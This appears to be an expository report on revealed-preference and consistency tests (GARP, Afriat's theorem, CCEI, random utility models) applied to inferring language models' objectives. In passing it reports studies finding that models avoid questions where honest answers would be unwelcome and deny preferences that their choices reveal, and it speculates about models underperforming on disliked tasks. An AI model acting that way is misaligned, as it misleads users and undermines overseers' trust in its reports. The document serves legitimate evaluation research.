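# Revealed-preference and choice-consistency methods for inferring AI objectives

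## Choices as evidence of what a system aims at

Revealed-preference methods infer what a chooser wants from what it chooses. Economists developed them to study shoppers, and added tests of whether a set of choices is consistent enough to count as pursuing a goal. Since 2023 researchers have applied these methods to AI, mostly to large language models, the systems that produce chatbots' text. They have published rankings of what models prefer, numerical scales fitted to those rankings, and exchange rates between lives in different countries implied by a model's answers.

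In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models 500 short descriptions of possible events, two at a time. The descriptions included "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". They asked each model which of two states of the world it would prefer and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice, a question that allows only one of two options as the answer.

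Suppose a model compares three outcomes in pairs and picks the fall in poverty over the kayak, the kayak over the fry cook job, and the fall in poverty over the job. (The outcomes are real, but I invented these answers.) These choices rank the fall in poverty first, the kayak second and the job last. If only the last answer changed, so that the model picked the job over the fall in poverty, the choices would form a cycle with no top outcome, because each outcome would beat one rival and lose to the other.

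A single triple is weak evidence either way. Three two-way answers can come out in eight combinations, six of which give a ranking and two a circle, so coin flips would produce a ranking three times in four. The evidence has to come from many triples, and 500 outcomes contain more than 20 million.

### Rankings and the numbers attached to them

The list of answers is a preference relation, which records the option the chooser picks or ranks higher in each pair compared. It is a ranking if it is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for every pair, the chooser either ranks one option higher or treats the two as exactly equal. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, a condition the circle violates.

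Completeness is demanding because it requires a chooser to be able to compare any two outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether anyone should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The same entry points out that completeness holds automatically if preference is nothing more than choice and the chooser cannot avoid choosing. A forced choice creates that situation, since a model with no view about kayaks and fry cooks still has to print a letter. Mazeika and colleagues therefore use a proxy for completeness, which is how decisively a model favors one outcome when they repeat the question and swap the order of the options. The proxy is loose because a model that splits its answers evenly may rank the two outcomes as equal, which satisfies completeness, or may have no ranking of them at all, which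 violates it.

Circular preferences can arise without carelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) has an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other balls are equally attractive. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. Each judgment is sensible by itself, but she can't use them to choose one box from all three. This is one reason to count circular preferences as evidence against a single underlying aim.

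If and only if a preference relation over a finite set of options is complete and transitive, one can assign numbers to the options so that the preferred option always has the higher number. Such an assignment is called a utility function. For the three outcomes in the first set of answers, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 would work, and so would 1,000, 2 and 1.9. Nothing in the answers favors either set, because a ranking determines only the order of the numbers. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal.

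When the numbers assigned to options record only their order, averaging them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with two even gambles, one between options numbered 2 and 4 and the other between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Relabeling the 5 as a 10 raises the second average to 5 and makes the second gamble look better, even though the order of the four options hasn't changed.

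A ranking alone cannot support the claim that a model cares *much* more about poverty than about kayaks. That claim requires a scale that measures distances between options, which researchers get by adding an assumption. They can assume independence, a condition on how a chooser ranks gambles, or a random utility model, which infers distance from how often the chooser picks one option over another. Even then, the scale has no natural zero and does not allow comparison between choosers. If one model's fitted utility for an outcome is 2 and another's is 1, it does not follow that the first model has a stronger preference for it.

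### Why anyone would look at choices

Developers can write down the values they want a model to have, but training does not copy that document into the model. They train it to predict text, then adjust it toward answers that people or automated graders score highly. Both stages change a very large number of numerical weights, none of which is labeled with a goal. The scoring rule records what the developers rewarded, and Mazeika and colleagues warn against mistaking that for the model's own values.

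Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, give some reason to think that a model's choices can favor things it was not trained to aim at. The 20 models they tested tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, and nearly all of them favored questions inviting abstract reflection over the practical ones people actually post online. Wang and colleagues argue that training for helpfulness and honesty would not predict these tendencies. Their argument relies on expectations about what the training should have produced. They had no access to the models from before the later training stages, so they could not test where the tendencies came from.

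Asking a model what it values may not reveal what it aims at, because its self-description is also an output of training, and developers have good reason to train that output carefully. According to Mazeika and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o may deny, when asked directly, that it prefers one country's population to another's, while the utilities fitted to its pairwise answers differ by country. At least one of the two must be a bad guide to what the model would do, but the mismatch does not show which, since the pairwise answers are also responses to prompts.

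Wang and colleagues note that a model that likes some tasks better than others might steer conversations toward them or work less hard on the rest, and a model without stable preferences might accept a series of trades that add up to a sure loss. Preferences also figure in arguments about the welfare of AI systems. None of the measurements requires a view on whether models feel anything. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another and take no position on experience.

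That definition requires less than the one most philosophers use. They treat a preference as a judgment that *explains* choices, and consistent choices do not establish that such a judgment exists. Most people would put a fall in world poverty above a kayak. A model that merely reproduced common opinion would do so too, and its choices would be consistent. Mazeika and colleagues ask whether models parrot opinions or have value systems that shape their decisions, and consistency alone cannot answer that. The ranking would be much better evidence of a value system if it also predicted what the model does when nobody is asking it to rank things.

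### Samuelson's programme

Economists once had the same problem with people. The theorists of the 1870s treated utility as an amount of pleasure, which nobody could observe. By the 1930s their successors had dropped the amounts and kept only the ranking of options from better to worse. Hands describes this history in *The Road to Rationalization* as a long search for an observable basis for the theory.

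In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson argued in *Economica* that economists had not moved far enough away from relying on introspection. If we cannot learn by introspection how a person's utility behaves, he reasoned, we cannot learn that way how she would trade one good against another either. Utility had also turned out to be a circular explanation of behavior, since a shopper was said to buy what gives her utility, and the evidence for the utility was that she bought it. He proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice, with no reference to mental states.

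The core of the proposal, according to Hands, is the consistency condition that someone who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not. Prices and budgets determine what is available. Say a shopper buys basket A in May, when basket B would have cost no more. In June prices change and she buys B. If she could still have afforded A, her choices conflict. Otherwise they are consistent, and an observer can infer that the price change left her worse off, because she has ended up with a basket she had passed over. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson wanted to judge from choices alone whether a price change had helped or hurt a consumer. A later condition, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), extends the check to chains of purchases of any length.

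Economists adopted the mathematics of revealed preference but mostly not the philosophy behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, they largely went on treating preferences as something in the mind, and Samuelson himself may have changed his view. The term "revealed preference" was also loose well before anyone applied it to software. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes a broad programme containing several sharply different theories. Wong, in *The Foundation of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, is harsher and disputes both that the programme was ever completed and that Samuelson's papers on it agree with one another.

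### A chooser that answers by sampling

The May-and-June argument assumes that the shopper's tastes did not change, and an economist cannot rerun May to check. As Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, economists work mainly with choices that people happened to make, whereas researchers who build decision-making programs can generate millions of runs at almost no cost. Experiments on language models are much closer to the second situation. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on queries for their whole study of 20 models.

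Each question can also start a fresh context, meaning a conversation with no earlier text. The model then has no record of its previous answers, so its choices cannot be affected by boredom with the questions or by a deliberate effort to match earlier answers. The absence of circular choices is therefore stronger evidence of consistent preferences than it would be in a person who remembers her earlier answers.

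The drawback of this convenience is that the answers depend on what the context contains, so "the model's preferences" always means its preferences under some prompt. Mazeika and colleagues also asked their question after telling the model to be a particular politician. The utilities fitted to a simulated Bernie Sanders and a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13.

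Then there is chance. A language model does not output a letter directly. It computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the leading candidate. If only "A" and "B" are in the running, with scores $z_A$ and $z_B$ and temperature $T$, the probability of "A" is

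$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/T}}$$

With a score difference of 1 in favor of "A", the model prints "A" about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 it prints "A" every time, so its choices no longer distinguish a small score difference from a large one. Shoppers have no comparable setting for an economist to adjust.

For most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1. When they tested other temperatures on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the average utilities they recovered at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. For GPT-4o, the number of samples mattered more than the temperature. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of users affect models' trust and cooperation, reads the probabilities of the two answer letters directly instead of sampling. It presents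 every pair in both orders, because a model may favor one letter regardless of which option it labels.

### What happens after the answer

Samuelson's shopper spent money on one basket of goods and went home without the other. A language model owns nothing and pays nothing, and it does not receive the kayak if it picks it. An experiment can instead vary what happens as a result of the model's answer.

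In a hypothetical choice, the model chooses between described outcomes, and its answer causes neither. The kayak and the fall in poverty are examples of such outcomes. In a scenario choice, the model chooses an action in a described case, also without consequence. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu, Wang and Han (2025) told a model that it controlled a trolley heading for five people and asked whether it would switch to a track where the trolley would kill one. In a consequential choice, the model must then carry out or undergo the result. For instance, Wang and colleagues had models choose whether to convert 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius or 80, and do the conversions in the same reply.

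Wang and colleagues compare their design to paying subjects in an economics experiment, with the task itself as the stake. The comparison partly holds, because the model actually produces the longer or shorter list. But it is unclear whether a longer list requires more effort from the model, and they use the amount of text produced as a proxy for effort because nobody has a better measure.

The literature uses "revealed preference" for all three kinds of choice. *Social Priors* and Wang and colleagues reserve it for choices that the model must carry out. Gu, Wang and Han used it for the trolley problem, but Wang and colleagues object that the model faced no actual choice there. Mazeika and colleagues classify their own hypothetical questions as stated preferences when they set out their method, then write of "revealed preferences" when they test its robustness. For people, stated preferences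 are what they say and revealed preferences are what they buy. The distinction is harder to draw for language models because everything they do in these experiments is text, and answering "A" is the same act whether or not a task follows. Since the label doesn't show which kind of choice a model faced, this report names the kind for each experiment below.

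## Axioms of consistent choice and what they prove

An observer can check a model's choices against one another, whether or not they have consequences, much as economists use Samuelson's condition to check a shopper's purchases. The data are a list of purchases, each with the prices at the time and the bundle the shopper bought, meaning the quantity of every good. If another bundle would have cost no more, economists call the bundle she bought *revealed preferred* to it. If the other bundle would have cost less, the preference is strict, assuming that shoppers want more rather than less. She could have bought the cheaper bundle and spent the change on something extra, so she can't have thought the two equally good.

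Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, from 1938, rules out cases where two different bundles are each revealed preferred to the other. It does not rule out longer cycles of revealed preference, which matter once there are three goods.

| Week | Price of apple, bread, cheese | Bought for $4 | Would have cost $3 | Would have cost $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | apple and cheese | apple and bread | bread and cheese |
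| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | apple and bread | bread and cheese | apple and cheese |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | bread and cheese | apple and cheese | apple and bread |

No two weeks conflict directly. Each week she passed over one bundle she could afford, but in the week when she bought that bundle, the one she had chosen over it cost $5, which was more than she had. But she chose apple and cheese over apple and bread, apple and bread over bread and cheese, and bread and cheese over apple and cheese, so her choices form a cycle. With only two goods, any inconsistent set of purchases contains a pair in direct conflict. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) show that choices satisfying the weak axiom fit a chooser with a separate "local" utility function for each pairwise choice, which is a good deal less than having one aim.

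The strong axiom, which Hendrik Houthakker added in 1950, rules out circles of any length. It is a little too strict about ties. Say tea and coffee cost the same, and a shopper buys four teas and six coffees on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday, at the same prices. Each bundle was affordable when she bought the other, so she violates the strong axiom, though she may simply not care which drink she has. GARP allows for this. Write $p_t$ for the prices at purchase $t$, $x_t$ for the bundle, and $p_t \cdot x_t$ for its cost. GARP requires that if $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$, directly or through a chain, then

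$$p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s$$

so that $x_t$ was not strictly cheaper when the shopper bought $x_s$. In the wording of Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, the data must contain no revealed-preference cycle with a strict relation in it.

### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is exactly the condition under which a utility function can account for a finite list of purchases. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the theorem as an equivalence between GARP and two other conditions. One is that some continuous utility function, increasing and concave (so that, roughly, extra units are worth no more than earlier ones), has every purchase as its best affordable bundle. The other is that one can find a number $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each purchase so that, for every pair,

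$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of the bundle the agent bought at time $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the value of an extra unit of money then. Under the inequality, a bundle $x_s$ that would have cost more than the one bought can be better by at most what the extra money was worth, and if $x_s$ would have cost less, it must be worse.

For example, an agent choosing between bundles of two goods might buy (1, 2) at prices (1, 2), spending 5 when (2, 1) would have cost 4. At prices (2, 1), it might buy (2, 1), again spending 5 when (1, 2) would have cost 4. The inequalities become $u_2 - u_1 \le -\lambda_1$ and $u_1 - u_2 \le -\lambda_2$, so each bundle has to be worse than the other. Adding them gives $0 \le -(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible because both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are positive, so no utility function fits these choices.

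Now let the agent buy (3, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 3) at prices (2, 1). Both purchases cost 5, and each bundle would have cost 7 at the other's prices, so neither was a live option when the agent bought the other. Setting both utilities to 0 and both values of money to 1 satisfies the inequalities. From those numbers one can write down a utility function for any quantities $a$ and $b$:

$$U(a,b) = \min\{\,a + 2b - 5,\; 2a + b - 5\,\}$$

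Both purchases score exactly 0, and no bundle within either budget scores higher. Solving the inequalities therefore both tests the data and produces a utility function. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) gives short proofs that a solution exists whenever GARP holds. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Varian (1982) presents the method's practical advantage, which is that an economist can test for utility maximization, recover preferences and forecast demand without first guessing a formula for utility.

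Without the assumption that more is better, any data would be consistent with utility maximization, because the chooser could be indifferent to everything. Requiring utility to be concave doesn't rule out any additional data. Andrews notes that if the data fit any utility function for which there is always a better bundle nearby, they also fit a concave one.

### Scoring near misses

GARP either holds or fails, so an agent that chooses consistently in 99 purchases and slips once can fail it. In 1973 Afriat proposed a score that economists now call the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. It shrinks each budget to a fraction $e$ of what the agent spent, so a bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most that reduced amount. Lowering $e$ removes comparisons, starting with those in which the other bundle would have cost nearly as much as the agent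 spent. The CCEI is the largest $e$ at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP.

In the two-good violation, each alternative cost 4 out of a budget of 5. When $e$ is above 0.8, both strict comparisons remain and contradict each other. At $e = 0.8$, the alternatives cost exactly as much as the shrunken budgets, so only ties remain, which do not violate GARP. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. For the shopper with the apples, bread and cheese, it is 0.75.

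Economists often read a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that the chooser wasted up to a fifth of the budget. Andrews reports that Echenique has raised substantive concerns about common interpretations of the index. The worst violation sets the score, so a dataset with one violation and a dataset with fifty both score 0.8 if their worst violations are equally severe at that level.

The CCEI can also miss a violation entirely. In a modified example, the agent has 7 to spend at prices (2, 1) and buys the bundle (3, 1). At prices (1, 2), that bundle would have cost 5, exactly as much as the bundle (1, 2) that the agent bought. So the bundle (1, 2) is revealed preferred to (3, 1), but only through a tie in cost, while (3, 1) is strictly revealed preferred to (1, 2), which would have cost only 4 at prices (2, 1). These choices violate GARP, but shrinking the budgets by any amount removes the tie, so the CCEI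 is 1. Andrews proves that an experimenter can avoid this problem by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, provided that the agent spends its whole budget and decides each purchase separately. Exact ties then have probability zero.

Another family of scores measures how much money a trader could in principle extract from the agent. In the original two-good violation, a trader could buy each bundle for 4 at the prices where the agent passes it over, and sell it to the agent for 5 at the prices where the agent chooses it. Across the two bundles, the trader makes a profit of 2 on sales of 10. According to Andrews, these money-pump indices are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump after a tiny change in what the agent buys.

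### Tests that anyone would pass

A high consistency score means little if the test was easy to pass. If prices stay the same and a person's budget grows from 10 to 20 to 30, no spending pattern can violate GARP, because she could not have afforded a richer day's purchases on a poorer day. Budgets can expose a conflict only if their lines cross, so that part of each line lies inside the other budget.

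Even when budget lines cross, an agent that chooses at random may rarely fail the test. In the two-good violation, both budgets were 5, at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1). An agent violates GARP there only if its choice on each line falls inside the other budget, and only a third of each line does. An agent that picked a random point on each line would violate GARP one time in nine, so it would pass the test 89% of the time despite having no preferences. If the budget at prices (2, 1) were 10 instead of 5, the lines would touch only at a corner and the random agent would always pass.

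A test's power is its ability to catch inconsistent choosers. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring it by simulating random choosers on the same budgets, and a CCEI should always be reported with that comparison. Adding budgets raises power quickly, since 25 budgets give 300 pairs to compare. Adding goods also raises power, because it makes chains like the apples, bread and cheese example possible. Andrews accepts that the budget test Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 in 2023 had enough power for its purpose, but he notes that it used two goods and relatively few budgets, and he expects harder tests to expose more inconsistency.

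### Gambles and the independence axiom

Budget choices show which bundles an agent ranks higher but not by how much. To measure the strength of preferences, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used choices between gambles in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their approach leads to expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the orthodox account of how one ought to choose under uncertainty. An expected-utility maximizer multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds the results and chooses the gamble with the highest total.

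Four axioms are together equivalent to choosing in this way. Completeness and transitivity are the same as before, but apply to gambles. Continuity requires that if someone prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$, some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is exactly as good to her as $M$. This rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. (Nobody can refute continuity with a finite number of questions, as Andrews points out.) The last axiom is independence. For any gamble $N$ and any probability $p$ above zero,

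$$L \succsim M \quad\text{if and only if}\quad pL + (1-p)N \succsim pM + (1-p)N$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". The reasoning is that with probability $1-p$ the chooser gets $N$ whatever she picked, so that branch shouldn't affect the decision.

The common-ratio test checks independence with two questions. The opening question offers $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000. The follow-up cuts both chances to a quarter, giving a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000. Set the utility of winning nothing to zero. Someone who takes the sure money and maximizes expected utility must have

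$$u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$$

and dividing both sides by four gives

$$0.25\,u(3000) > 0.20\,u(4000)$$

So she must take the 25% chance in the follow-up, and someone who gambles in the opening question must take the 20% chance. Independence allows caution in both questions, even though the opening gamble is worth $3,200 on average, but it doesn't allow caution in one and boldness in the other.

People often switch in this way. Maurice Allais published problems of this type in 1953, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put these amounts, in Israeli currency, to 95 people in *Prospect Theory* (1979). In one question, 80% took the sure 3,000, and in the other, 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. Some of those who switch can defend their choices by saying that losing hurts more after turning down certain money than after taking a long shot. If that disappointment is part of the outcome, "nothing"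 means different things in the two questions and they haven't violated independence. This defense is reasonable for people, but it can also excuse almost any pair of choices, which causes trouble later.

If the axioms hold, choices between gambles determine how far apart the outcomes' utilities are. In the earlier example, the fall in poverty is the best outcome and gets a utility of 1, and the fry cook job is the worst and gets 0. The chooser then compares the kayak for certain with a gamble between the other two, and the odds are adjusted until she finds the options equally good. If that happens at a 30% chance of the fall in poverty, the kayak's utility is 0.3. Squaring all the utilities would keep their order but lower the kayak's to 0.09, which would wrongly predict her choices between gambles.

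The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Using 20 for the job and 120 for the fall in poverty puts the kayak at 50, and every choice between gambles comes out the same. The choices therefore fix everything about the scale except its origin and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The step from the job to the kayak is three-sevenths of the step from the kayak to the fall in poverty on either version, so comparing those steps makes sense. But the ratio of 120 to 20 doesn't mean that the fall in poverty is six times as good as the job, since that ratio depends on the origin.

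These distances still measure a chooser's willingness to gamble. Someone who dislikes risk and someone who has little use for an extra thousand dollars can give identical answers, and their fitted utilities will then be the same.

### Does incoherence cost anything?

None of this shows that an AI system *will* satisfy the axioms. The usual argument that it will is that violating them leaves an agent open to exploitation, through what philosophers call a money pump. The person in the earlier example prefers ornament box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. If she holds box 1 and a trader offers her box 3 for a cent, she accepts. She then pays a cent to swap box 3 for box 2, and another to swap box 2 for box 1. She has her original box back but is three cents poorer, and the trader can start again.

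People who violate independence are also vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose someone prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. She holds a ticket with a 25% chance of winning $3,000 in a draw. For a cent, a trader swaps it for a ticket that gives her an 80% chance of $4,000 if the same draw succeeds, which is a 20% chance overall. If the draw fails, she has lost a cent. If it succeeds, she pays another cent to exchange the 80% chance of $4,000 for a sure $3,000, which her old ticket would have paid, so she has lost two cents.

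Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued on similar grounds that self-improving AI systems would come to act as utility maximizers, because incoherent preferences waste resources. The general argument is that incoherent agents will accept trades that are certain to leave them worse off, and capable agents will avoid such trades, so capable agents will be coherent. Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025) that constructs such trades against language models, so these losses can occur in real systems.

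However, an agent can avoid these losses without satisfying the axioms. The ticket holder could see where the trades lead and refuse the first one. Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) concludes that the argument that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation fails. Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) argues that none of the theorems cited in support of that argument shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid choices that leave it worse off than it could have been.

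Thornley's main counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose it prefers A to A-minus, which is A with a dollar missing, and has no ranking of B against either. If it holds A, it may swap A for B, since it doesn't rank A higher, and then swap B for A-minus for the same reason, losing a dollar. Thornley's remedy is for the agent never to take an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, the agent then refuses A-minus and keeps B. It doesn't rank B below A, so it hasn't ended up with something it considers worse, and it still has no ranking of A and B.

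This seems right, but the rule makes the agent's response to an offer of A-minus for B depend on whether it once held A. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends the principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, which excludes such rules. John Wentworth and David Lorell raise a different objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade, and they argue that the members would often all gain by agreeing in advance to let some disputed trades through. The committee would then act as though it had complete preferences. If so, such agents have a reason to fill the gaps, but only if they can bind themselves to the agreement, and this is a weaker conclusion than that they are open to certain loss.

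The theorems that do link incoherence to certain loss assume completeness in their setup. Andrews describes one of them, Bruno de Finetti's theorem that an agent's stated probabilities avoid a guaranteed loss exactly when they obey the laws of probability. If a model gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, a bettor who sells it both bets, each paying $1 if it wins, collects $1.10 and pays out $1. But the theorem requires the agent to state a price for every bet and accept either side at that price. An agent that could decline to bet on rain could avoid the ten-cent loss.

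Following Thornley's rule also requires a record of past choices. A language model that answers each question in a fresh context has no record of having given up A, so it can't follow the rule across questions, even if it would within one long task where its earlier choices stay in context. Inconsistency across isolated questions is therefore poor evidence that a model could be exploited during such a task. A model whose isolated answers look consistent may still accept a series of bad trades.

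### What a passed test establishes

Afriat's theorem holds in both directions, so if a model passes, its choices match those of an agent that always takes the available option ranked highest by some utility function. According to Andrews, no further test of the same data could then reject the model as irrational.

Very simple programs can choose as if they were maximizing a utility function. A one-line program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods will pass every budget test with a CCEI of 1, at any prices, because that split maximizes the product of the two quantities. A program that compares two descriptions and picks whichever comes first alphabetically makes complete and transitive choices. Neither program represents a goal in any form, though its author may have had one.

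Philosophers disagree about how much more a representation could establish. Elliott's *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* summarizes the standard theorem for expected utility, on which preferences that satisfy the axioms fit exactly one set of probabilities and utilities. This uniqueness, and any inference from it to the agent's beliefs and desires, depends on assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses Zynda's 2000 point that the same preferences also fit an agent whose degrees of belief are not probabilities and who maximizes some other quantity. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, conclude that such theorems can't establish what an agent's beliefs and utilities are, or that it ought to maximize expected utility. That seems to be the safer view for AI systems, because nobody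 has independent grounds for assuming that they work internally by multiplying probabilities and utilities.

Passing also guarantees nothing about options outside the test. Varian's forecasts narrow down new choices by assuming that the agent will continue to satisfy GARP. Suppose the agent that bought (3, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 3) at prices (2, 1) now has a budget of 4 at prices (1, 1), so it can afford either earlier bundle. If it continues to satisfy GARP, it must buy between one and three units of each good, which rules out half of the new budget line. The earlier purchases can't establish whether it will continue to satisfy GARP or, if it does, which bundle it will pick within that range.

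The strongest version of the worry is that a utility function can nearly always be found. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite Isaacs's *Duty and knowledge* (2014) for the argument that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. Isaacs's article is part of a debate about duty under uncertainty, and *Duty And Doubt*, a later paper in that debate, says that even Isaacs does not endorse it. The claim about fitting utility functions can be judged separately.

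Taken literally, it conflicts with the circles described above, since no numbers can put box 1 above box 2, box 2 above box 3 and box 3 above box 1. One way around this is to use a statistical procedure that returns best-fitting numbers for any set of answers, including circular ones. A poor fit is then the only sign that the answers are inconsistent. The other way is to describe the options more finely, as "box 1 when the alternative was box 2", "box 1 when the alternative was box 3", and so on. This gives six options instead of three, and the circle disappears because each option appears in only one comparison. The disappointed gambler's defense works in the same way.

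A utility function built like this predicts nothing, because no option ever comes up twice. The axioms therefore still have content despite the objection, but an experimenter has to decide what counts as the same option before looking at the choices. With a language model, this decision can change the result. Andrews observes that a model may respond differently when the same formal problem is worded differently, and he would count such differences as violations. An experimenter who treated every rewording as a new option would find fewer violations in the same answers. Ajayi and colleagues further conclude that what matters is whether the preferences extend to new cases, which a good fit to a fixed set of answers cannot show.

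## Fitting a utility scale to noisy choices

A language model asked to choose between the same two options 20 times may pick one 15 times and the other five times. The axioms of the previous section cannot represent that split, because they treat a preference as something a chooser either has or lacks. Random utility models, in which utility has a random part, use the split to estimate how far apart the two options are in utility. They place an option chosen 15 times in 20 a little above its rival, and one chosen 19 times in 20 well above.

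### From percentages to distances

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the oldest of these models in 1927. In his model, each time a chooser compares two options, each option's utility is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the chooser takes the option with the higher draw. Mazeika and colleagues fitted this model to their 500 outcomes, with a separate mean and variance for each.

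The chooser picks $x$ over $y$ when $U(x) - U(y)$ is above zero. If the two draws are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean $\mu_x - \mu_y$ and variance $\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$. (The variances add even though the utilities subtract, since both draws contribute noise.) Dividing the mean by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives the choice probability:

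$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.0, the kayak has a mean of 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5. The difference then has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 1, and $\Phi(0.6)$ is about 0.73, so the model picks the fall in poverty 73% of the time. If each variance were 2 instead, it would pick the fall in poverty 62% of the time.

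Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model, from 1952, replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve and gives each option a single number $\beta$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

This has the same form as the formula for the probability that a language model prints "A", with $\beta_i - \beta_j$ in place of the score difference divided by the temperature. However, the Bradley-Terry model assumes one fixed number per option, while a language model computes its scores for "A" and "B" afresh for every prompt, and those scores need not come from such numbers. In the Bradley-Terry model, if $\beta_i - \beta_j = 1$ and $\beta_j - \beta_k = 1$, then $\beta_i - \beta_k$ must be 2. A language model's actual answers may not fit this pattern.

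Researchers often report Bradley–Terry results on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. Wang and colleagues multiply each coefficient by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, so that every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. With a gap of 600 points, the higher-rated option has odds of $10^{1.5}$, or about 32 to 1, which is a 97% chance of winning. With a gap of 200 points, its chance is about 76%.

Their model also has a term for position bias, the tendency to pick an answer for its place or label. They add an intercept $\alpha$ to the advantage of whichever option comes first:

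$$P(\text{first option}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_{\text{first}} - \beta_{\text{second}} + \alpha)}}$$

The intercept can be large. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between occupational tasks that it then had to begin, its intercept was 964 Elo points, so it would favor the first of two equally attractive tasks by 257 to 1. GPT 5.4's intercept was −78, a mild lean toward the second task. The bias averaged 101 points in models that reason before answering and 417 in those that don't.

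Mazeika and colleagues instead ask each question in both orders and pool the answers. The two corrections give different distances between options. If one option is 400 points better than its rival, and the model has a 400-point bias toward whichever comes first, the better option wins 99% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Pooling gives 75%, which a fit without an intercept would convert to a gap of under 200 points, while a fit with an intercept recovers the full 400. Pooling prevents the bias from favoring either option, but it also compresses the scale. Which correction is better depends on what position bias means, which researchers dispute.

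### More than two options

The multinomial logit is the usual extension to choices among three or more actions. It adds to each option's utility an independent random term from a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. Statisticians chose this distribution because the difference between two such draws follows the logistic curve, so with two options the model reduces to Bradley and Terry's. With more options, each one's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its utility, excluding the random term.

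Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this to choices in medical scenarios. A model read a patient's details and then diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers fitted costs for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. Suppose those costs are 1, 3 and 0.5, and the model thinks the patient has a 20% chance of being ill. The expected cost is 0.8 for diagnosing the illness, 0.6 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The formula then gives these choices probabilities of 28%, 34% and 38%.

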